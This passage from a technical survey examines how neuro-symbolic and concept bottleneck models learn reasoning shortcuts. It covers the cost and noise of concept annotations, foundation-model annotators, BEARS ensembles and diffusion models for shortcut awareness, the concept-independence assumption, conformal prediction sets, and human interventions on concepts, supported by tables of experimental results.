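COOL combines concept supervision with concept rehearsal. The model continues to train on stored examples from earlier tasks, with a penalty for changing the concepts it assigns to them. Storing only the labels would not be enough, because a shortcut can fit the old labels as well as the correct mapping from inputs to concepts does.

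For example, a car might first learn from annotated frames to distinguish pedestrians from red lights, and then train on an unannotated task where both mean "stop". The new labels don't penalize confusing the two concepts, but the stored concept values do. On three new benchmarks, COOL continued to perform well where other strategies failed.

With rehearsal, one set of concept annotations can serve several tasks, provided that the concepts keep their meaning. But rehearsal preserves whatever the model learned at the start, so errors in the first annotations would persist too. A concept that first appears in a later task still needs its own annotations.

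### What annotation costs

The survey describes annotation campaigns as potentially expensive but doesn't give a price. Annotating 21 concepts in each of 16,082 BDD-OIA frames takes 337,722 yes-or-no judgements. CUB, a dataset of bird photographs that researchers often use to test concept models, has 112 concepts in its usual form, so annotating a thousand photographs takes 112,000 judgements.

The cost depends on who makes the judgements. If three people checked every concept label in the BDD-OIA training set at an assumed one cent per judgement, the total would be about $10,000. A medical dataset of the same size might need a specialist, who would take about 470 hours to make one pass at an assumed five seconds per judgement. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a company could afford a single pass over a driving dataset, and that expert time and rare combinations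 of concepts are harder to pay for.

Some concepts are hard to label at any price, because people disagree about them. For *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge the edge, shape and texture of leaves in photographs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 for edge, 0.34 for shape and only 0.05 for texture. Hiring more annotators would not make the texture labels reliable, so developers would need better images or a different concept.

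### Training on a fraction of the labels

Annotating only some of the training images reduces the cost. Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, tested this on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with several simple objects. Their network divides each image into "slots", ideally one per object, and processes every slot with the same weights, so what it learns from one labelled object applies to the others. It also learns from unlabelled images by reconstructing them.

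With 70,000 images, labelling 1% means labelling 700. The table shows the accuracy for four concepts.

| Share of images labelled | Shape | Colour | Size | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.4% | 21.8% | 88.1% | 83.6% |
| 5% | 80.8% | 44.5% | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| 15% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 97.4% | 94.1% |
| 25% | 84.1% | 82.1% | 97.5% | 93.9% |
| 100% | 93.1% | 91.4% | 98.8% | 96.8% |

Some concepts need far more labels than others. Size predictions are nearly as accurate with 5% of the labels as with all of them, whereas colour predictions are close to useless with 1%. This is partly because CLEVR has only two sizes but eight colours, so a random guess at size is right half the time.

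Rules that combine several concepts need more labels than these figures suggest. If errors in the four concepts were independent, the model would get all four right for about 11% of objects with 1% of the labels, 61% with 15% and 81% with all of them. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave the predicted concepts to Popper, a program that searches for logical rules. Popper could learn "contains a yellow sphere" with 1% of the labels, but it needed about 25% for a rule about a large blue sphere and a small yellow one, and 75% for "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube".

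They also tested the method on photographs of skin lesions, where the concepts were the diagnosis, the patient's age and the lesion's location on the body. With 1% of the labels, their model distinguished malignant from benign lesions in a second dataset with 74.7% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for a model built on DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network. On the original dataset, their model was less accurate than the DINOv2 model, at 65.7% compared with 81.5%.

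The rule "melanoma on the back" needs both the diagnosis and the location. With 15% to 50% of the labels, no model's concepts gave an F1 above 0.14 on it. With 75%, a model that processes the whole image reached about 0.9, while the two-slot version of the paper's own model stayed near 0.1. Dividing the image into objects was a disadvantage here, probably because a lesion's location isn't a property of a single object.

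These experiments don't test reasoning shortcuts directly, because the network learned its concepts without final labels and before any rules were introduced. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, K could supply some of the missing information, as it does when one labelled 4 also fixes 5. But the failures on combined rules would still matter, since one unreliable concept can spoil every rule that uses it.

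### Random errors in the annotations

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of random annotation errors. They flipped each yes-or-no concept label in the training data with a fixed probability, then trained concept bottleneck models on CUB and on AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs.

| Share of concept labels reversed | Concept accuracy, CUB | Label accuracy, CUB | Label accuracy, AwA2 |
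|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 41.9% |

On CUB, the model almost completely lost its ability to name the species when its concept accuracy fell from 96.5% to 85.4%. With 112 concepts, that drop raises the number of errors per photograph from about four to about sixteen, which is easily enough to confuse 200 similar species.

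The damage was also uneven, with about 23% of the concepts losing more accuracy than average. With 40% of labels reversed, accuracy was 39.6% for these concepts and 98.6% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all in this vulnerable group. A developer who looked only at average concept accuracy would miss this pattern.

Annotation errors are especially harmful for rare concepts. Suppose a concept is present in 2% of images and annotators get 10% of all labels wrong at random. They will correctly mark the concept as present in 1.8% of images and wrongly mark it as present in another 9.8%, so about 84% of the positive labels will be false.

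Noisy annotations damage two parts of a concept bottleneck model, because it learns both its concepts and the layer that turns concepts into labels. When Park and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its true value at test time, the model trained on clean data reached 99.8% label accuracy on CUB. The model trained with 40% of labels reversed reached only 53.1%, because its final layer was also wrong. Noisy annotations can't corrupt the prior knowledge K in this way, so if K is right, correcting all the concepts in a predictor such as DeepProbLog gives the right label.

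Different training methods recover some of the accuracy lost to reversed labels. Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes barely affect the training loss. On CUB, it raised label accuracy by 3.9 points with 20% of labels reversed, but by only 1 point with 40%. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a different concept loss, which preserved accuracy better than the standard one when 10% to 40% of labels were reversed.

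More data helps against random errors. If annotators reverse 20% of pedestrian labels regardless of the image, the prediction that best fits these labels gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.8 when there is one and 0.2 when there isn't, so the more probable answer is still correct. This holds for any error rate below 50%, given enough images. Repeated annotation also reduces random errors. If three people each make independent errors 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

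### Foundation models as annotators

Large pretrained models can label images far more cheaply than people can. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) examined three concept bottleneck designs that get their annotations from vision-language models. Two of them use CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a written description such as "a bird with a red crown". The third uses Grounding DINO, which looks for the described object and draws a box around it.

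Debole and colleagues compared the resulting concepts with expert annotations on three datasets. On some tasks, the machine annotations differed considerably from the experts', even when experts had written the descriptions. Many of the models still predicted the right label from poor concepts, so good label accuracy was not evidence of good annotation. Accurate concepts could also be flawed, because the score for "young", for example, might carry information about something else in the picture that helps predict the label.

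Stein and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, newer than CLIP and Grounding DINO, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They prompted the models to identify the concepts directly instead of annotating a training set, and a fixed program then derived the answer. Compared with networks trained on final answers alone, the prompted models scored 39 percentage points higher on family relationships in text and 15 points higher on CLEVR. The trained networks scored 11 points higher on sums of five digits, 25 points higher on handwritten arithmetic and 31 points higher on identifying plants from leaves.

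Shortcuts explain part of the trained networks' lead over prompted models. Stein and colleagues examined problems that the trained network solved and the prompted model did not. The trained network had identified the true concepts in 14% of these cases on CLEVR, 16% on leaves and none on family relationships. In most cases, it had reached the right answer from wrong concepts. Comparing only final answers therefore underrates the prompted models as sources of concepts.

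More recent models still make perceptual mistakes. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests seven kinds of visual task that people find easy, finds consistent weaknesses in current models despite their strong results on other benchmarks. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) analyses 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual reasoning tasks. On still images, 66% of the failures happened mainly because the model misread something in the picture.

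Recognising a red light is probably easier for a model than many of these tasks, so the benchmarks don't measure the error rate for ordinary annotation. But even small error rates add up over many concepts. A model that is right 98% of the time on each of 21 independent concepts would label every concept correctly in only about 65% of frames.

### Why systematic errors are worse

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* sorts the models' failures into eleven causes, such as misidentifying an object or misreading its orientation. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same cause. Combining several models by vote therefore removes fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent, because the models that make the same mistake outvote the ones that don't.

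More data doesn't help against such errors either. If an annotator always marks cyclists as pedestrians, the prediction that best fits the annotations makes the same mistake, and additional images reinforce it. In the count, the condition that annotated concepts map to themselves becomes that they map to whatever the annotator reports, which excludes the correct map when the annotator is consistently wrong.

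The effect of an annotation error depends on whether it changes the label that the concepts imply. In the left-turn frames of BDD-OIA, the annotated concepts implied one label and the data contained another. The two training terms therefore conflicted, and developers could detect this by applying K to the annotations. But suppose a vision-language model annotates some pedestrians at crossings as red lights. Both concepts imply "stop", so the annotations agree with every label. A reasoning shortcut then optimizes both training terms, and the correct map no longer fits the annotations. If the test annotations come from the same model, F1(C) will look perfect too.

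Developers who use machine annotations therefore also need some human annotations for training and testing. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) refines concepts from vision-language models with a small number of human annotations. These are most useful for concepts that K doesn't distinguish, such as pedestrians and red lights, because neither the labels nor a consistency check would reveal that a model had confused them.

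## Asking for labels where the model is unsure

In active learning, a program chooses which inputs people should annotate, usually those the model is least certain about. Developers train the model on the new annotations, then the program chooses the next batch. When used against reasoning shortcuts, the method should direct annotators to the concepts that the task labels don't determine.

In the running digit-addition task, labelling two digits removes all 59 shortcuts, but only if the digits come from different training pairs. People who chose two of the four digits at random would pick both from the same pair one time in three. Asking for labels where the model is least certain would avoid this if the model gave equal probability to all 60 maps that fit the sums. It would be least certain about 4 and 5, which have ten possible readings each, so the program would request one of those first.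 That label would settle both digits, leaving the model uncertain only about 3 and 2, so the second request would be for one of them.

### Why ordinary predictors choose badly

Training usually leads an ordinary NeSy predictor to one of the 60 maps, and it becomes confident in that map's readings, right or wrong, instead of spreading its probability over all 60. Its uncertainty is then no use for choosing which labels to ask for.

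*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) measured this overconfidence with the expected calibration error (ECE). ECE groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. It is 0 when confidence matches accuracy in every group.

On MNIST-Half, the addition task with the digits 0 to 4, DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks got at least 98% of the labels right but only about 43% of the digits. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.7 for concepts and at most 0.02 for labels. Uncertainty about the label doesn't help find shortcuts either, because the label predictions are confident and almost always correct.

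### Training networks to disagree

BEARS, short for "BE Aware of Reasoning Shortcuts", replaces the concept extractor with an ensemble of several networks, each of which should learn a different way to fit the labels. For example, one network might classify both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", while another classifies both as "pedestrian". Averaging their outputs gives each concept a probability of 0.5 whenever a pedestrian or a red light is in view. The average stays confident about green lights, which both networks recognise, and about the label, because either concept implies "stop".

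The method has four steps:

1. Train one network on the labels and K in the usual way.
2. Train another network with two extra terms that reward it for differing from the networks before it, and repeat until the ensemble is large enough.
3. Average the networks' concept probabilities, with equal weights.
4. Use the entropy of this average as the measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one combination of concepts and highest when the probability is evenly spread.

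In step 2, network number t maximises the average over the training data of

log p_t(y | x; K) + γ₁ · KL(p_t(C | x) ‖ p̄_t(C | x)) + γ₂ · H(p_t(C | x)),

where p̄_t is the average concept distribution of networks 1 to t. The log-probability rewards correct labels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new network's concepts are from the average. It is 0 if all the networks agree, and it reaches its maximum, log t, if the new network puts its probability only on combinations that the earlier ones rule out. H is the new network's own entropy, and developers choose the weights γ₁ and γ₂.

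The two extra terms come from the fact that the entropy of the networks' equally weighted average equals their mean divergence from that average plus their mean entropy. Raising either term makes the ensemble less certain. The label term limits where this can happen, because when only one combination of concepts fits a label, a network that chooses another loses accuracy.

In theory, an ensemble may need as many members as there are maps that fit the labels. Marconato and colleagues found that 5 to 10 were enough in practice. They used five for the MNIST tasks and Kandinsky, a relative of Kand-Logic, and 20 for BDD-OIA. Two members can be enough if their shortcuts conflict strongly.

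The table gives the concept ECE on test data similar to the training data. Training for the standard ensemble also rewards diversity, but doesn't take K into account.

| Task and predictor | Predictor alone | Standard ensemble | BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| MNIST-Half, Semantic Loss | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| MNIST-Half, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
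| BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

BEARS made the predictors less overconfident but no better at identifying digits on MNIST-Half, where concept accuracy was 43% with or without it. On BDD-OIA, concept F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.42, while label F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.70.

On MNIST-Half, the ensemble was uncertain about every digit except 0. A prediction of "1" is doubtful even though the training sums determine how a model classifies images of 1s, because one of the task's two shortcuts also classifies 3s as 1s.

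### The active-learning experiment

Marconato and colleagues tested whether using this uncertainty to choose which objects to label reduces the number of labels needed on their version of the Kandinsky task. The model sees two images that share a pattern of shapes and colours, such as "all objects have the same colour", and must decide whether a third image has it too. Each example contains nine objects, which the network processes one at a time. The training set had 4,000 examples, so annotators could have labelled up to 36,000 objects.

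The researchers first gave DeepProbLog the shape and colour of ten red squares. Without these it could not learn the task at all, and with them it reached high label accuracy through a shortcut. At each step, the program then selected the ten objects with the highest entropy over shape and colour together, and the model received both concepts for each. They compared three ways of choosing:

| Model | How the program chose objects | Concept accuracy |
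|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog with BEARS | Highest entropy of the ensemble | Over 90% after 50 queries |
| DeepProbLog | Highest entropy of the single model | Levelled off at about 75% |
| DeepProbLog | At random | Levelled off at about 75% |

For the single model, using entropy to choose where to ask for labels was no better than choosing at random, as expected given its overconfidence. Label accuracy was high in all three cases.

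The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing better objects to label, because both baselines used a single network and no ensemble was trained with randomly chosen objects. Averaging several networks can improve concepts by itself, as it did on BDD-OIA without any annotations. The researchers also tuned the weight of the concept loss separately, to 25 for the single model and 10 for the ensemble. The experiment covers only one synthetic task, with objects already cut out of the images, so the saving in labels could be quite different on street scenes.

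### Why independent concepts block awareness

BEARS needs several networks because most NeSy predictors treat concepts as independent given the input. They multiply the individual concepts' probabilities, which makes the calculation much faster but restricts the kinds of uncertainty they can express.

*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the restriction with the XOR of two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1. The label is 1 if the digits differ, so a model that swaps 0 and 1 still predicts the label correctly. If the true digits are (1, 0), a shortcut-aware model should therefore give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each.

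An independent model can't do this. To be equally unsure about both digits, it must give each a probability of 0.5 of being 1. Multiplying these probabilities puts 0.25 on each of the four pairs, including (1, 1) and (0, 0), which yield the wrong label. The probability of the correct label falls to 0.5. More generally, if the model gives the first digit probability p of being 1 and the second probability q, the correct label has probability

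p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q,

which equals 1 only when one of the two probabilities is 1 and the other is 0. Training on labels therefore pushes the model to be certain of one reading. In 20 training runs, every model learned to predict the labels, and 11 of them had swapped the digits.

An ensemble avoids the problem because averaging models that each treat the concepts as independent can give a distribution in which they are dependent. If one network is certain of (1, 0) and another of (0, 1), the average gives 0.5 to each of these pairs and 0 to the other two.

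Van Krieken and colleagues also proved that independent models can be shortcut-aware only when the concept combinations that the shortcuts confuse agree on some concepts and include every possible combination of the others. This condition holds if the label depends only on C1, because the model can then be certain of C1 and undecided about C2. It fails in the stopping task, where an independent model that is unsure about both concepts must give some probability to "neither", which implies "go".

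Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, disagree that independence is a problem. In their experiments, it helped learning by preventing a "winner-take-all" effect, in which a model settles on one of several acceptable answers. They trace the earlier criticism to a non-standard training loss that leaves out negative examples. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the test problem in this paper has no shortcuts. Its label is 0 only when both digits are 1, so those examples teach the model to recognise a 1, and the rest then teach it to recognise a 0.

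Van Krieken and colleagues tested three kinds of model on both problems. The joint model has one output for each pair of digits, and the autoregressive model uses its prediction for the first digit to predict the second. The "uniform" loss rewards equal probability for all pairs that fit the label. Every model in the table got more than 99% of the labels right.

| Model and loss | Concept ECE on XOR (has a shortcut) | Concept accuracy on the problem without shortcuts |
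|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard loss | 0.55 | 99.9% |
| Joint, standard loss | 0.45 | 69.3% |
| Joint, uniform loss | 0.07 | 75.7% |
| Autoregressive, standard loss | 0.55 | 99.9% |
| Autoregressive, uniform loss | 0.10 | 88.8% |

Assuming that concepts are independent does no harm when the labels determine the concepts, and it can help a model learn them. When the labels fit more than one set of concepts, the assumption prevents the model from expressing that uncertainty. Dropping the assumption isn't enough, because the joint and autoregressive models were still overconfident on XOR with the standard loss. The uniform loss made them shortcut-aware, but it lowered the autoregressive model's concept accuracy by 11 points where there was no shortcut.

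### A single model instead of an ensemble

A neurosymbolic diffusion model can express dependencies between concepts with a single network. The model in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) starts with every concept hidden and reveals the values over several steps. At each step, the network predicts the hidden concepts independently of one another, but it can use the values already revealed.

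In the XOR example, the network might give both digits a probability of 0.5 at first. If the program then samples a 1 for the first digit, the network can predict 0 for the second with certainty. If it samples a 0, the network predicts 1. Over many samples, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each appear half the time, and the label is always right. To predict a label, the program samples several combinations, applies K to each and takes the most common result.

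Training is harder because the true concepts are unknown. The program uses the current model to sample combinations of concept values that fit the label, hides some of the values and trains the network to restore them. Another loss term rewards correct labels, and an entropy term encourages the samples to cover all the combinations that fit.

The researchers compared their model with BEARS over ten runs. In the table, BEARS and the undefended predictor both use DeepProbLog.

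| Task and measure | No defence | BEARS | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, concept accuracy | 42.8% | 43.3% | 71.2% |
| MNIST-Half, concept ECE | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, concept accuracy | 0.4% | 0.5% | 20.3% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, concept ECE | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| BDD-OIA, concept F1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| BDD-OIA, concept ECE | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The diffusion model was far better than BEARS on the digit tasks but slightly worse on BDD-OIA. Its digit results depend on the entropy term. Those in the table use a version that considers only combinations allowed by the label and requires a compact logical representation of K. A simpler version, which ignores the label, gave an ECE of 0.38 on MNIST-Half, about the same as BEARS. The BDD-OIA results come from the simpler version.

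The higher concept accuracy is not guaranteed, because the labels in these tasks still fit several maps. Marconato and colleagues' 2026 survey lists ensembles and diffusion models as ways to make a predictor aware of shortcuts, separately from methods that remove them. Van Krieken and colleagues suggest using their model's uncertainty to request labels, but their comparison with BEARS measures calibration and accuracy, not how many annotations this would save.

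A diffusion model can also handle larger problems than methods that rely on exact inference. On a path-finding task with 900 map squares and five possible weights for each, it found a shortest path 97.4% of the time.

### Ontologies, prediction sets and language-model annotators

Three papers from 2026 extend these ideas, but only one directly tests shortcut-awareness. *Moose* (Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that define classes and their relations, such as the Gene Ontology in biology and SNOMED CT in medicine. Moose converts an ontology into a logical circuit that serves as K. It then uses other facts about the same objects to learn concepts that have no labels.

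Mashkova and colleagues combined Moose with BEARS and with a diffusion model, and tested both combinations for reasoning shortcuts. BEARS gave more accurate concepts, while the diffusion model's were better calibrated. On the digit tasks above, the diffusion model did better on both accuracy and calibration, so the better choice depends on the task.

*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) replaces single predictions with sets of possible answers. Its method, COCOCO, uses conformal prediction, which guarantees that the set contains the true answer with a chosen probability. To get 90% coverage for "pedestrian", developers might annotate 99 new frames and score each as 1 minus the probability the model gives the correct value. The 90th-smallest score becomes the threshold, and the set for each later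 frame includes every value that scores no higher.

COCOCO builds sets for both concepts and labels, then uses K to remove members of each set that are inconsistent with the other. Suppose the label is the sum of two digits. The first digit could be 4 or 5, the second must be 6, and the label set contains 10 and 12. COCOCO removes 5, because 5 and 6 add up to 11, which isn't in the label set, and removes 12, because no pair adds up to it. This leaves the digits 4 and 6 with the label 10. A single pass is always enough to make the two sets consistent.

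The coverage guarantee holds even if the model has learned a shortcut, but only on average over all inputs. If the model confidently misses pedestrians in 20% of frames, the threshold will be so high that nearly every set contains both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", which is a useful warning. If it misses them in only 5% of frames, the sets can omit "pedestrian" in all of those frames and still achieve 90% coverage.

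Covering many concepts jointly also takes more data. For 90% joint coverage of BDD-OIA's 21 concepts, the standard construction allows each concept an error rate of 0.1/21, or about 0.5%. At that rate, it needs at least 209 annotated examples per concept before it can exclude any value. Bortolotti and colleagues cite shortcuts as a reason for the method and evaluate it on eight datasets, but coverage and set size don't distinguish errors caused by shortcuts from other errors.

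Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, use a large language model as the annotator. The language model proposes yes-or-no concepts, and the links between them, for a text-classification task, and a small model learns one predictor for each concept. For a restaurant review, judgements of the food and the service might feed into an overall impression, which determines the label.

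The program looks for texts that meet three criteria: the small model is uncertain about important concepts in them, they would change its predictors in different ways, and they are unlike the texts already annotated. On eight benchmarks, dropping any one criterion lowered accuracy on the final label, but that measure does not test for reasoning shortcuts.

Requesting labels for unfamiliar texts may not help when a model is confidently wrong. Yu and Zhao compare texts by the concepts the small model predicts. If a model gives two different things the same concept, as when it confuses pedestrians with red lights, they look alike by this measure, which then provides no reason to request labels for both.

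### When uncertainty misses a shortcut

BEARS takes longer to train as the number of networks grows, and each new network has to be compared with those before it. On MNIST-Half, a training step for the fifth network took nearly seven times as long as one for plain DeepProbLog. Active learning adds more training after each batch of annotations. This training is inexpensive for digit images, but for a large vision network it could cost more than the annotations saved.

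Ensembles also depend on their members being different. When Marconato and colleagues set the weights γ₁ and γ₂ too low, the networks tended to converge on the same shortcut, while weights that were too high made the networks differ but could leave them fitting the labels poorly. The researchers tested a range of weights and chose among them based on label performance and diversity.

Averaging the networks' predictions doesn't reveal a shortcut that they all share. If every network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the average is as confident as a single network, and the program won't request labels for pedestrians. Suppose each of five networks, trained without the diversity terms, had an independent 50% chance of taking a particular shortcut. All five would take it about 3% of the time. If the shortcut were easier to learn than the true concepts and each network had a 90% chance of taking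 it, all five would take it 59% of the time.

The diversity terms reduce this risk but don't remove it, because they reward any difference in the predicted concepts. Networks could give different predictions for the type of obstacle on the road and still all classify a pedestrian as a red light. For BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues count more than 10⁹⁰⁰ possible shortcuts, and an ensemble of 20 networks can represent very few of them. Developers who want to catch shared shortcuts should therefore also have people annotate some randomly chosen inputs.

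High uncertainty doesn't always indicate a shortcut. A blurred photograph can make every network unsure, and the program may then request labels for images that people can't read. The identity behind BEARS suggests ranking inputs by how much the networks diverge and ignoring the uncertainty they share. The Kandinsky experiment used total entropy, which doesn't separate divergence from shared uncertainty.

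Active learning also assumes that the annotator answers correctly. In the Kandinsky experiment, the answers came from the dataset's own annotations, so they contained no human mistakes. The program requests labels for exactly those concepts that can't be checked against K. If someone labels a 4 as a 3 in the running example, the model will read 5 as 6, and the sum will still be 9. With so few labels, one such mistake can lock in a shortcut. Asking three people about each of 50 objects would take just 150 answers, but this helps only against random mistakes.

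## People correcting a model's concepts

People can also correct a model's concepts after training. In an intervention, a reviewer replaces a wrong concept with its correct value and the program recomputes the label. The model's weights stay the same, so it will make the same mistake on the next similar input. Other methods retrain the model on people's corrections, which can remove the mistake. Both approaches require someone to notice the wrong concept, which is unlikely with a reasoning shortcut because the label is right.

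### How shortcuts defeat interventions

One of the 35 shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd reads the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 3, 5, 7, 3 and 5. A model with this shortcut reads an image of 2 and 8 as 5 and 5, and it predicts the right sum, 10. A reviewer who checks only wrong answers will never look at this image. Correcting only the first digit changes the sum to 2 + 5 = 7, and correcting only the second changes it to 5 + 8 = 13, so either correction improves the concepts but makes the label wrong. On the even pairs in the training data, this model's label accuracy is 100% with no corrections, 0% with one digit corrected per pair and 100% with both corrected.

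The label was right because one reading was 3 too high and the other 3 too low. In general, let e_i be the predicted value of digit i minus its true value. After a reviewer corrects the digits in a set T, the sum is right only if

Σ over i not in T of e_i = 0.

When errors in a model's digits cancel in the sum, reviewers have to correct them together to keep the label right. If the errors in a sum of four digits are +3, −3, +1 and −1, a reviewer can correct the first two and keep the right label, because the other two still cancel. If the errors in a sum of three digits are +1, +1 and −2, the first correction makes the label wrong, and it stays wrong until the reviewer has corrected all three.

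With other rules, the order of the corrections can matter. Suppose there is a pedestrian in front of a car and no red light, but the car's network predicts only a red light. The label stays "stop" if the reviewer adds the pedestrian before removing the red light, but changes to "go" partway through if the reviewer removes the red light first, because neither concept is then present. The program should recompute the label only after the reviewer has checked every concept.

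Reviewers also need to check a random sample of the model's correct answers. If a shortcut affects 5% of them, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. If it affects 1%, reviewers need a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

Interventions work better once a shortcut produces wrong labels. If the model above reads odd digits correctly, it reads 2 and 3 as 5 and 3 and predicts 8 instead of 5. The wrong sum gives the reviewer a reason to check the digits, and correcting the misread 2 fixes the sum. But a developer who tests only on pairs like those in the training data won't see these errors.

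Checking every concept also gives the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. A reviewer who is right about each digit 80% of the time, independently, gets both digits right 64% of the time. If the model misread both digits but got the sum right, a full review by this person would usually improve the concepts, but it could make the sum wrong up to 36% of the time.

### Interventions with simulated reviewers

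Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced interventions in 2020, in the paper that popularised concept bottleneck models. They simulated a reviewer by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's annotations, and label accuracy rose. Most later studies have used the same kind of test.

Interventions are more complicated in these models than in a predictor with fixed rules, because the final layer often receives a raw score for each concept, and a probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite score. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the usual workaround, in which "yes" sets the score to the 95th percentile of its observed values and "no" sets it to the 5th. They object that the score may also carry other information about the image, which the correction overwrites.

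Even corrections based on concept annotations can make a model's correct answers wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests interventions on the full test sets of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and CUB, the bird dataset. The intervention adjusts the scores of concepts annotated as present.

| Dataset | Label accuracy before | Label accuracy after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
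|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.74% | 87.06% | 41.08% | 2.67% |
| CUB | 76.46% | 83.16% | 60.67% | 9.92% |

On CUB, this amounts to roughly 830 wrong answers corrected and 440 right answers made wrong. The experiment doesn't establish why those right answers changed. Possible causes include compensating errors and a final layer that gives some concepts the wrong weight.

Some tests can't detect this kind of damage because they simulate corrections only on images that the model has misclassified. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses such a test. Suppressing a concept that was not in the image led to the right label for 19% more images than in an older design, but the test doesn't measure how many right answers such corrections would spoil.

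### Perfect, expert and language-model correctors

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark in which they control both the concepts and the rule that produces the label. The images show two types of fictional robot, Glorps and Drents, which differ in features such as foot shape. The researchers compared three correctors: a perfect one, a simulated expert who is right about every concept 80% of the time, and a language model that looks at the image.

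They also varied the list of concepts. The complete list contains the seven concepts in the true rule, while the incomplete list contains twelve that annotators might write down after seeing a sample of robots. Robots have ten kinds of feet, five pointed and five flat, but the training sample includes only six, so the incomplete list has one concept for each of those six and lacks the other four.

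The table gives the label accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model, averaged over ten training runs. An ordinary neural network without concepts reached 88%.

| Concept list and corrector | No corrections | Up to one concept | Up to three concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, perfect | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Complete, expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
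| Complete, language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Incomplete, perfect | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Incomplete, expert | 77.6% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| Incomplete, language model | 77.6% | 80.5% | 80.7% | 80.3% |

With the complete list, the simulated expert helped most when it corrected only one concept. Further corrections lowered accuracy, probably because the expert started overwriting concepts that the model had right. A person should replace a prediction only when they are more likely to be right than the model, so developers need to know the person's and the model's error rates for each concept.

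Correctors with similar average accuracy can differ widely in how much they improve a model. The language model and the expert each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the language model recovered only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the expert. Its errors were mostly about whether the robot has knees, where it did no better than chance. The concept bottleneck model also detected knees at chance level, so this concept needed correcting most often. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two correctors' answers on knees alone, the language model's corrections produced the larger gain.

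People correcting a model's concepts can't add one that isn't on the list. In the test set, 40% of robots have one of the four kinds of feet missing from the incomplete list, so the correct value of every listed foot concept is "no" for these robots. With all concepts corrected, the model classified 77% of them correctly, compared with 92% of the other robots. With the complete list, it classified 91% and 93% correctly.

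Three newer designs pass extra information from the image to the final layer, which might have made up for the missing concept. None of them beat the ordinary network on the incomplete list, even with perfect corrections, and Skirzyński and colleagues traced each failure to a different cause:

- The concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a vector instead of a single number, did encode the shape of unfamiliar feet. But it encoded them differently from familiar feet, so a classifier trained on familiar feet could not reliably use the information.
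- The probabilistic model replaces a corrected concept's vector with a standard one for "present" or "absent". For concepts it couldn't detect, these two vectors were nearly identical, so a correction removed information from the image and added almost none.
- The energy-based model uses one encoding of the image for both concepts and labels. Training it on the incomplete concepts made that encoding less useful, and removing the concept terms from training raised accuracy by 8 points.

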